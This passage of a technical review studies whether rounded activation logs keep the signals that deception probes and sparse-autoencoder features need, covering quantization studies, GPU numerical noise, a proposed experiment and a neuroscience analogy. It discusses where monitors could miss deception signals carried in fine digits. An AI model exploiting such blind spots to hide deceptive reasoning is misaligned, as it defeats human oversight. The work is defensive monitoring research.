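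Duan recorded recall at a low false-positive rate but reported it only as a median over all updates, including fine-tuning. For the high-stakes probe, AUC fell by 0.014 and recall by 0.117. The test sets are also small, with about 150 harmless examples each. A 1% false-positive limit therefore allows one false alarm, and the threshold depends on the one or two highest-scoring harmless examples. The AUC results for quantization are good, but recall at low false-positive rates is still mostly untested.

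A probe's error rates at a fixed threshold can change greatly while its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later release without changing the probe or threshold. When the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. With the next version of the instruction-tuned model, the probe instead missed more harmful prompts. Recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

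An update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change their order, so AUC stays the same, but some examples cross the threshold. Shire and Kim report nine cases in which they reset the threshold after a base-model update, using stored harmless prompts. The false-positive rate returned to its target in all nine. Rounding logged activations is a much smaller change than an ordinary model update, but it can shift scores in a similar way. For example, a wide deadzone shrinks all the scores towards zero.

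In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) came closer to isolating precision by keeping the trained model and changing how it computes. Khatri trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models with four to eight billion parameters, then ran each probe on activations that the same model had produced in other number formats (FP32, BF16 or FP16) or with other batch sizes.

For activations at the end of the prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and fewer than one verdict in a thousand changed. Recall at 1% false positives changed by at most 0.34 points. The share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers mostly cancelled. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, since they work on harder examples with stricter thresholds.

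FP16 failed outright on Gemma-3-4B, whose activations exceed the largest value the format can store. When the model ran in FP16, every vector recorded from its middle and later layers was invalid. Activations logged in FP16 would exceed the same limit even if the model ran in BF16.

### SAE features on rounded weights

Reduced precision degrades individual features more than probes. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through original and rounded versions of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and extracted features from both with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original. Duan rounded only the weights, using one step size for each output of a weight matrix.

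For every feature that fired on more than one token in a thousand, Duan computed the correlation between its strength in the original model and in the rounded one. Gemma-2-2B had 7,144 such features at the layer tested. Duan classed a feature as "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, "degraded" if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and "damaged" if it was below 0.5.

| Weights | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
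|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| INT7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| INT6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| INT5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| INT4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Pythia-70M shows a similar decline, with 98% of features surviving at INT8, 62% at INT6 and 15% at INT4. Most of the features that fail at INT6 are blurred but still respond to roughly the right text.

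At INT7, Gemma's perplexity improves while nearly a fifth of its features degrade. The improvement recurred in five different samples of text, but the baseline looks wrong. Before any rounding, the model has a perplexity of 459 in this set-up, or 46 with more context, whereas Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured 8.73 for Gemma-2-2B. Something in the evaluation was probably impairing the model, so the improvement may not occur in normal use. The feature measurements used the same short blocks of text, so the survival rates for Gemma are less certain than their reported precision implies. The closed-book results on rounded activations agree with the general warning that perplexity is a poor guide to what happened inside the model.

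A feature's peak strength in the original model is the best single predictor of whether it survives rounding. At INT6, only 5% of the Gemma features in the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% in the strongest. A regression on four simple statistics of the original features predicted which ones survived with an AUC of 0.97, so an engineer could identify most of the vulnerable features before rounding.

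Features that fire rarely were no more fragile than others, and once Duan accounted for strength, they survived somewhat better. This is reassuring when a monitor has to detect a rare trigger, provided the feature is strong when it fires.

Features that fail under rounding also tend to fail when small weights are deleted. Duan deleted the smallest weights until perplexity was about as bad as at INT6. The features lost this way overlapped with those lost to rounding by 79% on Gemma and 86% on Pythia. Weak features, like obscure facts, seem to be generally fragile to disturbance.

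Feature survival also depended heavily on depth. In Pythia-70M, 99.95% of features survived INT6 at layer 2, compared with 62% at layer 4. Errors from rounded weights build up from layer to layer, but errors in a log do not, so an INT6 log of an unrounded model could preserve many more features than an INT6 model does. It could also preserve fewer if outliers make the log's rounding step large.

### How probes can survive when features do not

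The two Duan studies agree that eight-bit precision does little harm, since probes lose almost nothing and 99% of features survive. Their results seem to conflict at lower precision, but their methods produce different amounts of rounding error. The probe study used NF4, GPTQ and AWQ, which choose levels or adjust weights to limit the error. The feature study rounded each weight to the nearest level, so two models with the same number of bits per weight can have quite different activations.

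Duan also uses a stricter threshold than the probe study. A probe with Gaussian scores and two equally sized classes whose means are four standard deviations apart has an AUC of 0.998. If noise lowers the correlation between the old and new scores to 0.9, the cutoff for an SAE feature to count as surviving, the AUC is still 0.97. The correlation would have to fall to about 0.84 for the drop in AUC to count as large in the probe study. Many features that Duan classes as degraded would therefore have passed by the probe study's standard.

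The feature study's stricter criterion may suit a monitor better because, in this example, the noise that lowers AUC from 0.998 to 0.97 also lowers recall at a 1% false positive rate from 95% to 65%.

The share of features that survive depends heavily on the correlation threshold used to define survival. With Pythia at INT6, 80% of features survive at a threshold of 0.8 and 44% at 0.95.

Signal strength explains much of the remaining difference between probes and SAE features. Training a probe finds the direction that best separates two classes, and the probe study excluded any probe with an AUC below 0.75 at the start. An SAE dictionary has no such filter, so it includes thousands of features of every strength, and the weakest quarter lowers the survival rate. A monitor built on one of those weak features would probably be as fragile as the feature.

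The effect of reduced precision also depends on how a tool turns activations into an answer. A two-way probe often has a wide margin, but a tool that picks the best of many candidates can change its answer when two are nearly tied. One such tool is the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation into a prediction of the next token. *LensLapse* (2026) found that 8-bit quantization of a small model left only 52% of the lens's top predictions unchanged late in training, or 71% with finer step sizes. Khatri saw the same contrast on a smaller scale, with one slight numerical disturbance changing 0.14% of probe classifications but 2.1% of the model's own next-token choices.

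### Truth and lies in quantized models

Probes can also separate true statements from false ones in models with 4-bit weights. Aiersilan (2026) tested 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. The weights were in NF4, but the models computed their activations in BF16. Linear probes at the best layer reached AUCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four sets of correct and hallucinated answers. More complex probes improved on this by at most 0.01, which suggests the signal lies mostly along one direction.

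Aiersilan trained and tested the probes on the same quantized models, without an unquantized baseline, so the results don't show how much quantization degraded the probes. Each dataset had 400 items, with 80 used for testing. Only about 40 of those 80 were truthful, so one false alarm gives a false alarm rate of about 2.5%. The answers came from the benchmarks, not the models, so the probes were detecting false answers in a model's input. That may be easier than detecting a false answer the model is about to generate.

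Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, compared quantized models' answers with the truth signal in their activations. They asked models to judge simple statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. They also wrote six honest instructions, six neutral ones and six deceptive ones that told the model to lie.

Without such instructions, 4-bit weights made little difference to most answers. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly in its original form, and 95.1% or 96.8% at four bits, depending on the quantization method. At two bits, one version scored 85.1% and another 68.5%. One exception at four bits was Qwen2.5-14B, whose accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" fell from 91.8% to 73.7% when quantized with AWQ, but rose slightly with GPTQ.

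The deceptive instructions often turned correct answers into false ones. But probes trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B still separated true from false statements almost perfectly in the upper layers, in both the original model and the 4-bit one. The full-precision models also gave false answers under the same instructions, so the results don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that quantization makes models deceptive.

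A more sensitive measure did show some loss. Fu and colleagues divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, and found the highest ratios in the original models. Rounding the weights had brought the groups closer together, but the probes still made few errors.

A working probe also does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is unchanged. Shire and Kim describe concurrent work in which a probe for harmful requests kept its AUC after compression, but this did not ensure that the compressed model still refused those requests.

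*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025), a study of unquantized models, raises a problem for interpreting these probes. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to lie cut its accuracy on simple statements from 97% to 10%. Mistral-7B mostly ignored the instruction, and its accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%. For Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, linear probes could predict the model's answer under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions.

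Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of instruction. If a model lies almost every time, the true statements are almost exactly the ones it will call false. A probe for truth and a probe for the coming answer then use the same boundary with the labels swapped, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two the activation represents. A deception monitor needs to detect both the truth and the coming answer, or at least needs a probe that works without information about which instruction the model received.

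In their SAE results for Llama, the features active under honest and deceptive instructions diverged most between layers 10 and 16. A few features were active under one kind of instruction and almost inactive under the other. Judging by Duan's results on peak strength, rounding should have little effect on features like these, but it might change some summary statistics. Long and colleagues count a feature as active if its average strength exceeds one millionth, so rounding could change the measured overlap between two sets of features without affecting any strong feature.

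Both studies examine lies that the prompt openly requests. Deception that a model produces without being asked may leave a weaker signal, and rounding is most likely to obscure weak signals.

### Rounding only the log

The monitoring question requires a different experiment, in which a full-precision model runs normally and only its logged activations are rounded. No published study appears to have done this for deception probes.

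A few studies come close. Khatri changed the format of the whole model and stored the resulting activations in FP32. *HIVE* (2026) describes a hallucination detector trained on compressed activations, but it reduces each vector to 64 numbers by random projection and stores those in FP16. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded residual vectors from Pythia models and read them with sparse dictionaries to learn how rounding differs from noise, but they did not test monitors for deception.

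Most of the missing experiment would take little compute, because the model has to run only once. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing the last prompt token's activations at all 32 layers takes about 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 prompts. Researchers could then round copies of these vectors in as many ways as they liked. Working from stored vectors also keeps the text fixed. In Khatri's experiment, small numerical differences sometimes led the model to write different words. Twenty tokens into an answer, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the text had diverged, compared with 0.15% where it had not.

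A reasonable design would cover these settings:

| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Bits per coordinate | 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2, with the original BF16 as the baseline |
| Step size | One per token, one per block of 128 coordinates, or one fixed in advance for each layer |
| Rotation | None, or across the full width of the vector |
| Signal | Strong and weak deception probes, at early, middle and late layers |
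| Probe after rounding | Unchanged, with a new threshold, or retrained |
| Main measure | Recall at 1% false positives |

The first three rows give 30 log formats. The fixed step is worth including because it is simple to deploy and can be surprisingly harmful. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) examines models that turn text into vectors for search. With one fixed scale per tensor, rounding activations to eight bits disturbed the results about as much as rounding weights to four bits, and much more than rounding weights to eight bits.

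The prompts should include lies on request, because they are easy to label, and harder cases such as sleeper agents and models that sabotage a task without admitting it. Linear probes may not be enough for these harder cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites evidence that different forms of deception lie along different directions, and tests a probe that uses attention across both layers and tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists other alternatives to simple linear probes, including attention, moving averages over tokens and SAE features. The study should include at least one of these designs, since a more flexible probe might recover more information from a rounded vector or might be more sensitive to the rounding.

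"Weak" should mean that the signal is small compared with the rounding noise. A probe with a poor AUC at full precision would be a bad test, because it has little performance to lose. One way to get accurate probes on progressively smaller signals is to train a strong probe, remove its direction from the activations, train another on what remains, and repeat. To test the theoretical prediction, researchers could discard the probes that don't work at full precision and plot the recall of the others against the ratio of each probe's spread to the rounding noise.

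Measuring a 1% false-positive rate accurately takes many harmless examples. With 150, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the rate itself. With 10,000, it is 0.1 percentage points. The examples used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to test it.

Comparing the three versions of each probe would show what kind of failure rounding causes. If a new threshold restores recall, the scores have only shifted. If only retraining restores it, the signal is still readable but in a different form. If retraining fails too, either the rounded vector lacks the information or that type of probe cannot extract it.

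### Testing whether the model uses the missing digits

None of this would show whether the model itself uses the remainder $R = X - Q(X)$. To test that, researchers could take an activation $X_a$ from a prompt that the model answers honestly and $X_b$ from a matched prompt that it answers with a lie, and build

$$X' = Q(X_a) + \frac{\Delta_a}{\Delta_b}\,R_b$$

where $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$ are the two step sizes. The scaling keeps the borrowed remainder within half a step of $Q(X_a)$. Apart from exact ties, $X'$ therefore rounds to the same log entry as $X_a$ on the same grid. If the log uses a rotation, the swap takes place in the rotated coordinates.

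The researchers would make this replacement at one layer, for every token of the prompt, and let the model finish. One-word answers such as "true" and "false" work best, because the first word depends on the prompt only through the activations at that layer, so any change in the answer must come from digits missing from the log.

Using a remainder from any other prompt might disturb the model, so the control uses a remainder from a second honest prompt. If remainders from deceptive prompts produce more lies than remainders from honest ones, the digits missing from the log carry information about deception that affects the model's behaviour. This result would be unsurprising at two or three bits without rotation, because the remainder then contains most of the ordinary signal. It would be much more worrying with an INT8 log or a rotated 4-bit log.

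A second run that replaces $X_b$ with the plain rounded vector $Q(X_b)$ would help explain why a probe failed. If the model still lies, the rounded vectors contain enough information to produce the lie, and a better probe might find the signal in the existing log. If the model stops lying, rounding has removed or distorted information that the lie depended on, and the remedy is a more precise log or a different quantizer.

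## Measurements of numerical noise in deployed inference

A model can produce slightly different activations each time it runs the same prompt, so some of the digits that a log drops vary by chance. This variation sets a *noise floor*, and a model cannot reliably use a signal below it. In the later layers of a BF16 model, the noise is at least as large as the rounding error of a typical INT8 log but smaller than that of an INT4 log.

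### Why the same prompt gives different activations

Floating-point addition rounds its result at every step, so the total can depend on the order of the steps. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, which has no values between 1 and 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, the exact total of 1.0043 is above the midpoint of about 1.0039 and rounds up to 1.0078. If they are added to 1 one at a time, each sum is below the midpoint and rounds back to 1.

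- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is just past the midpoint and rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

FP32 gives 1.0043 in both orders.

A GPU computes each coordinate of an activation by adding up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on the GPU. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that numerical variation rarely comes from GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, although this is a common explanation. Repeating one BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

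The usual cause is a change in *batch size*, the number of requests the server processes together, which rises and falls with traffic. In a large batch, each core can compute complete sums for different requests. In a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the software may switch to a kernel that splits each sum between several cores and then adds the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the totals.

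Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU model, software, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size all stayed the same. The text of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Only a few models with integer weights varied between runs, because their kernels added numbers in whatever order the cores finished. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that the default attention software on an H100 GPU also gave varying results, even for a single prompt running alone.

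Changing the hardware or software can cause larger differences. Each generation of NVIDIA GPU has its own way of grouping additions in its matrix-multiplication units and of approximating functions such as exponentials. When Cankaya moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, the model's hidden states changed by 1–5% of their length.

### How far the outputs diverge

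Small differences can grow because each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token and in theory gives the same answer every time. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers. All the runs matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

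Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which varied the GPU type (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table shows standard deviations across the configurations on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For output length, they calculated the standard deviation for each problem and then averaged the results.

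| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Output length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning, which gives small differences more time to grow. Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy varied by up to 9% and response length by up to 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the best and worst configurations were further apart than that.

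The accuracy figure is large partly because AIME has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation for the first model was 1.04 points. Even so, the text of more than 90% of that model's answers to these problems differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

### How rounding error builds up

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced numerical error through five models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model in lower precision and in FP32 on the same tokens, then compared the activations layer by layer.

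Most of the error comes from rounding at the boundaries between kernels. Inside a kernel, a "BF16" model does most of its additions in FP32, then rounds to BF16 when the kernel writes its result to memory. To confirm this, the researchers ran everything in FP32 and reduced precision only at the boundaries. The more bits they kept there, the fewer final answers changed. Attention is a partial exception because its kernels also round intermediate results internally.

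The order of addition still matters because it can change which way a sum rounds when it falls near the midpoint between two BF16 values. The FP32 sums 1.00390 and 1.00391 differ by only 0.00001, but they lie on opposite sides of such a midpoint, so the kernel rounds the first down to 1 and the second up to 1.0078.

Each layer then inherits error from the layers below, and from earlier tokens through the KV cache, and adds its own. Zhu and colleagues found that the mean squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth. They measured absolute error, so part of this growth may occur because the residual stream gets larger in later layers.

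They also counted how often the final answers to 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions differed from the FP32 answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The typical error per coordinate is the root mean squared error just before the output scores are computed.

| Method of computation | Typical final error | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.036 | 8.03% |
| FP16 | 0.0051 | 3.84% |
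| HEAL | 0.00011 | 0.07% |
| FP32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% |

HEAL is a method for approaching FP32 precision on 16-bit hardware. It stores keys and values as 16-bit integers and splits other activations into a 16-bit number and a 16-bit remainder. Each token takes 70–120% longer to generate with HEAL than in BF16, while full FP32 takes 4 to 13 times as long.

Zhu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-14B suggest that the share of changed answers rises gradually with numerical error. Between HEAL and FP16, the error grows about 45-fold and the share of changed answers about 55-fold, which is close to proportional. Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that small errors are harmless until they pass a threshold, after which changed answers rise sharply. A proportional rise can look like a threshold when the errors span several powers of ten.

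### Near-ties between tokens

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain why there may be no threshold. They measured the margin between the two highest-scoring tokens at 2.6 million positions. The margin is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two tokens' probabilities, measured in nats, so a margin of 0.1 means the leading token is about 10% more probable than the runner-up.

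The margin at a typical position was between 4 and 19 nats, depending on the model, far too large for rounding to overcome. But about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 below 0.001. Reducing the noise therefore shrinks the share of vulnerable positions proportionally but doesn't eliminate it.

When Cooper and colleagues switched between types of GPU in BF16, the margin typically shifted by 0.063 nats. If $\rho$ is the share of positions per nat of margin near zero, and $|\Delta|$ is the size of the shift, the chance that a given token changes is roughly

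$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,|\Delta|$$

The factor of one half is there because only a shift towards the runner-up can change the token. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a shift of 0.063, $p$ is about 0.3% per token, so the chance of at least one change in a 300-token answer is about 61%. In their experiments, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the three GPU types, depending on the model and benchmark.

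Qi and colleagues recorded one such change. At the 280th token of an answer, one candidate token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two candidates. BF16 values in that range are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step changed the rest of the text.

### Making inference reproducible

Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab released in 2025, add numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the software uses one kernel configuration for every batch instead of picking the fastest. For attention, it splits the earlier tokens into fixed-size pieces. With 1,000 tokens in the cache, for example, it uses three pieces of 256 and one of 232, even though four pieces of 250 would divide the work more evenly.

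With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but matrix multiplication was about 20% slower. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even with an improved attention kernel.

The overhead of reproducible inference has since fallen. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), two common serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, now include batch-invariant kernels. Cankaya cites a technical report in which DeepSeek describes the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels for DeepSeek-V4 as minimal. Qi and colleagues use ordinary kernels but fix the batch size and the dimensions of the arrays that the kernels process. This adds less than 1% to the running time of standard PyTorch batching but guarantees identical results only within one fixed set-up.

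Getting the same bits from different types of GPU is harder. Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 but computes in FP32, so differences remain but rarely change a token. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of every FP32 addition in the linear layers and avoided the matrix units whose arithmetic varies between GPU generations. The outputs of these layers were identical on three types of GPU, and the system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Only one problem, in one of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, still gave different text, because they had not fixed the order of additions in an attention kernel.

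### The noise-floor argument

Suppose a model has to tell two cases apart using a signal that differs by $d$ between them, and the noise in that signal has standard deviation $\sigma$. For Gaussian noise and equally common cases, the best threshold lies halfway between the two, and the model chooses wrongly with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

A signal equal to one standard deviation of the noise gives the wrong result 31% of the time. At a tenth of a standard deviation, the error rate is 48%, barely better than guessing. Amplifying the signal later cannot lower these error rates. A log can therefore omit digits well below the noise floor without losing anything the model could reliably use.

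The digits that matter most for monitoring lie above the noise floor but below the precision of the log. To estimate how many there are, take a coordinate just above 1 in a vector with a root-mean-square value of 1 and a crest factor of 4, and suppose that the only noise is one BF16 rounding. The BF16 step there is 1/128. The gap between log precision and that step, in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{4/127}{1/128} \approx 2.0 \ \text{ at INT8}, \qquad \log_2\frac{4/7}{1/128} \approx 6.2 \ \text{ at INT4}$$

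The gap is wider for smaller coordinates because BF16 levels are closer together near zero. For a coordinate near 0.1, the gap is about 6 bits at INT8 and 10 bits at INT4.

These estimates are too high for most layers, because a real activation carries error from many earlier roundings. In the five models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the typical BF16 error in the final vector was 0.036 to 0.068 per coordinate. If that vector has a root-mean-square value near 1, the error is four to seven times as large as the 0.009 that INT8 rounding adds, so an INT8 log would keep essentially every digit above the noise. INT4 rounding adds 0.165, so an INT4 log would lose only 1 to 2 bits above the noise.

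Zhu and colleagues compared BF16 with FP32, which may not show how much two BF16 runs differ from each other, because those runs may share some errors. Cankaya measured the difference between runs directly by comparing CUDA versions. A change of 1–5% corresponds to 0.01–0.05 per coordinate, which again leaves no gap at INT8 and a gap of about 2 to 4 bits at INT4. Early layers have accumulated less noise, so their gaps are closer to the single-rounding estimates.

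### Signals spread over many coordinates

A later layer can add up a faint signal over many coordinates, as a probe does, so a model can use a signal that is smaller than the noise in each coordinate. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation 0.05, and a feature shifts each one by only 0.005. If a layer sums the coordinates using equal weights, scaled so that the weight vector has length 1, the feature shifts the sum by 0.005 × 64 = 0.32, while the noise in the sum is still 0.05. A threshold halfway between the expected sums with and without the feature gives the wrong answer about 0.07% of the time.

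A probe on an INT8 log would read this feature almost as well as the model does. On an INT4 log, rounding error raises the total noise to about 0.17, and the probe is wrong about 18% of the time. A monitor reading one token from the INT4 log therefore could not rely on the feature, even though the model could.

The example assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, but a model is more sensitive to some directions than others. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that random changes the size of normal differences between GPUs left a model's performance essentially intact, while deliberately chosen changes of the same size could severely disrupt it. This result is compatible with the noise-floor argument if $d$ and $\sigma$ refer to the direction the model uses, but measurements of average error per coordinate don't give the noise in that direction.

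### When the noise floor falls

Deterministic serving removes run-to-run variation, so a given prompt produces the same last digits every time. Rounding error remains and still varies from one prompt to another. A general mechanism for deception has to work on many prompts, so this error still acts as noise for it. A mechanism that only had to recognise one exact context could use much finer digits, because the rounding errors in that context would repeat exactly.

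Training could also teach a model to use finer digits if the training and serving software produced identical numbers. The two normally produce slightly different numbers, so a model gains little in training from depending on the last digits. Thinking Machines Lab made them match bit for bit in a reinforcement learning experiment to keep training stable. Training ran smoothly, whereas with mismatched numbers and no correction the reward collapsed partway through. Matching the numbers also removes one obstacle to learning from finer digits, but the experiment did not test whether the model used them.

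Computing in higher precision lowers the noise floor for every prompt. With HEAL, the final error in Qwen3-14B falls to about 0.00011. Under the same assumption about the size of the vector, the gap grows to about 6 bits at INT8 and more than 10 at INT4. A log that is adequate for a model run in BF16 could therefore miss usable digits when the model runs in higher precision. The model might not use those digits, especially if it was trained in BF16 and had little opportunity to learn to.

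### Changed answers as evidence

Changed answers prove that fine digits can affect the output, and these changes can have practical consequences. Qi and colleagues found that changing the batch altered a model's function call in two of 188 test queries, and an agent acting on the altered call would behave differently.

The changes look random, however. Zhu and colleagues inspected changed answers by hand and found that many, especially at higher precision, came from questions on which the model was already uncertain between options. In one of their tests, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 4-bit weights answered 1,273 medical questions. Switching from FP32 to 16-bit computation changed 14.5% of its answers but left its accuracy unchanged at 72.43%, so the switch corrected as many answers as it made wrong.

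Organised computation in the fine digits should leave a different pattern from noise. It could change tokens that the model would otherwise have chosen by a wide margin, or push answers consistently towards one kind of behaviour. Cooper and colleagues found that in BF16 the median margin where two runs first diverged was 0.125 nats. Using only the margins and the noise, they also predicted how often answers would diverge, typically overestimating the rate by a factor of about 1.5. That leaves few changes for any other mechanism to explain, at least on the mathematics and science questions they used. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on prompts where a model has a reason to deceive.

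## Evidence from neuroscience on the precision of neural codes

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute for decades about whether the brain uses the exact times of nerve cells' brief electrical pulses or only how many arrive. A coarse recording captures what drives behaviour only if the counts are enough. Experimental results differ between circuits.

### Spikes, rates and time bins

A neuron's pulses, called *spikes*, are nearly identical, so only their number and timing can carry a message. A neuron that fires ten spikes in half a second has a firing rate of 20 per second. Moving each spike by a few milliseconds changes the message under a *timing code* but not under a *rate code*, where only the firing rate matters.

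To compare rate and timing codes, researchers divide a recording into time bins. *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli* (Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues, 2008) treats a 32-millisecond stretch as a "word". With 2 ms bins, the word has 16 binary digits, each 1 if the bin contains a spike and 0 if not. With 8 ms bins, it is a list of four spike counts, and with a single 32 ms bin, it is the total count. Rate and timing codes are therefore two ends of a scale set by bin width. Wider bins discard fine timing much as a larger quantizer step discards fine digits.

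### Irregular firing and the case for rates

Neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, respond differently each time an animal sees the same picture. Their spike counts vary roughly like those of a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at random. If such a neuron averages five spikes in 100 ms, the standard deviation is 2.2 spikes, or 45% of the average.

In the 1990s, Shadlen and Newsome argued that cortical neurons are too imprecise for a timing code. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* describes their model, in which many small inputs push a neuron's voltage up and down at random until it crosses the threshold for a spike. By then, the timing of the individual inputs is lost and only their average rate matters. To read that rate quickly, the brain has to average over many neurons. Averaging over 100 independent neurons like the one above reduces the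 error in a 100 ms count from 45% to 4.5%.

The review also raises objections. The model predicts small voltage fluctuations with a Gaussian distribution, but recordings from living animals show quiet periods broken by large, brief jumps, as if many inputs had arrived together. Averaging reduces error less when neurons vary together. If each pair of the 100 neurons had a correlation of 0.1, the error would be about 15%, and adding more neurons would barely reduce it.

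Neurons that fire irregularly may still be reliable. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, injected current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex. When they repeated a constant current, the number of spikes barely changed, but spike times varied more as the train went on, with a standard deviation of 31 ms by the last spike of a 0.9-second train. When they repeated the same fluctuating current, designed to resemble the input a neuron gets from its neighbours, spike times typically varied by only 1–2 ms, and by less than 1 ms in each cell's most reliable runs.

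Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) also found that cortical neurons fire much more regularly in slices than in living brains, and concluded that the mechanism that generates spikes does not cause the irregularity. The irregularity must then come from the input, and could be either signal or noise. Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked the connections between cells, so their experiment left out any noise those connections add. They also noted that a neuron's ability to fire precisely does not prove that the brain uses that precision.

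### One extra spike in a rat's cortex

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, estimated the noise by measuring how fast a tiny disturbance grows. They recorded from 40 neurons in the area of the cortex that handles whisker touch in anaesthetised rats. Using small pulses of current, they estimated that a typical single input raises a neuron's chance of firing by 0.019. Each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes about 28 ± 13 further spikes (1,500 × 0.019).

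In a second experiment, the researchers made single neurons fire and recorded the cells nearby. Those cells' firing rate rose by 0.03–0.065 spikes per second, close to the 0.04–0.08 predicted from the first experiment.

As a disturbance spreads, extra and missing spikes increasingly cancel, and it levels off as a permanent fluctuation in each neuron's voltage of an estimated 2.2–4.5 millivolts. Without this cancellation, if every spike caused 28 more, five steps would produce 17 million extra spikes. For a neuron to fire with 1 ms precision despite this noise, its voltage would have to jump by about twice the size of the fluctuation within 1 ms. Such jumps occurred about once every three hours per neuron. Jumps fast enough for 5 ms precision occurred less than once every 100 seconds.

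London and colleagues argue that the large effect of one extra spike is evidence against a code in which every spike matters. The extra spike cannot be identified from the network's later activity, so the brain needs a code that survives such disturbances, such as the average firing rate of a large population. Similarly, one BF16 rounding step can change the rest of a language model's answer even when the affected digit carried no information.

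London and colleagues restrict their conclusion to slowly changing stimuli and higher-order computation, and they acknowledge that large, fast voltage jumps may be more common in awake animals. Single neurons can also matter more than their argument suggests. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* points out that rodents can detect a rapid train of spikes that an experimenter triggers in one cortical cell.

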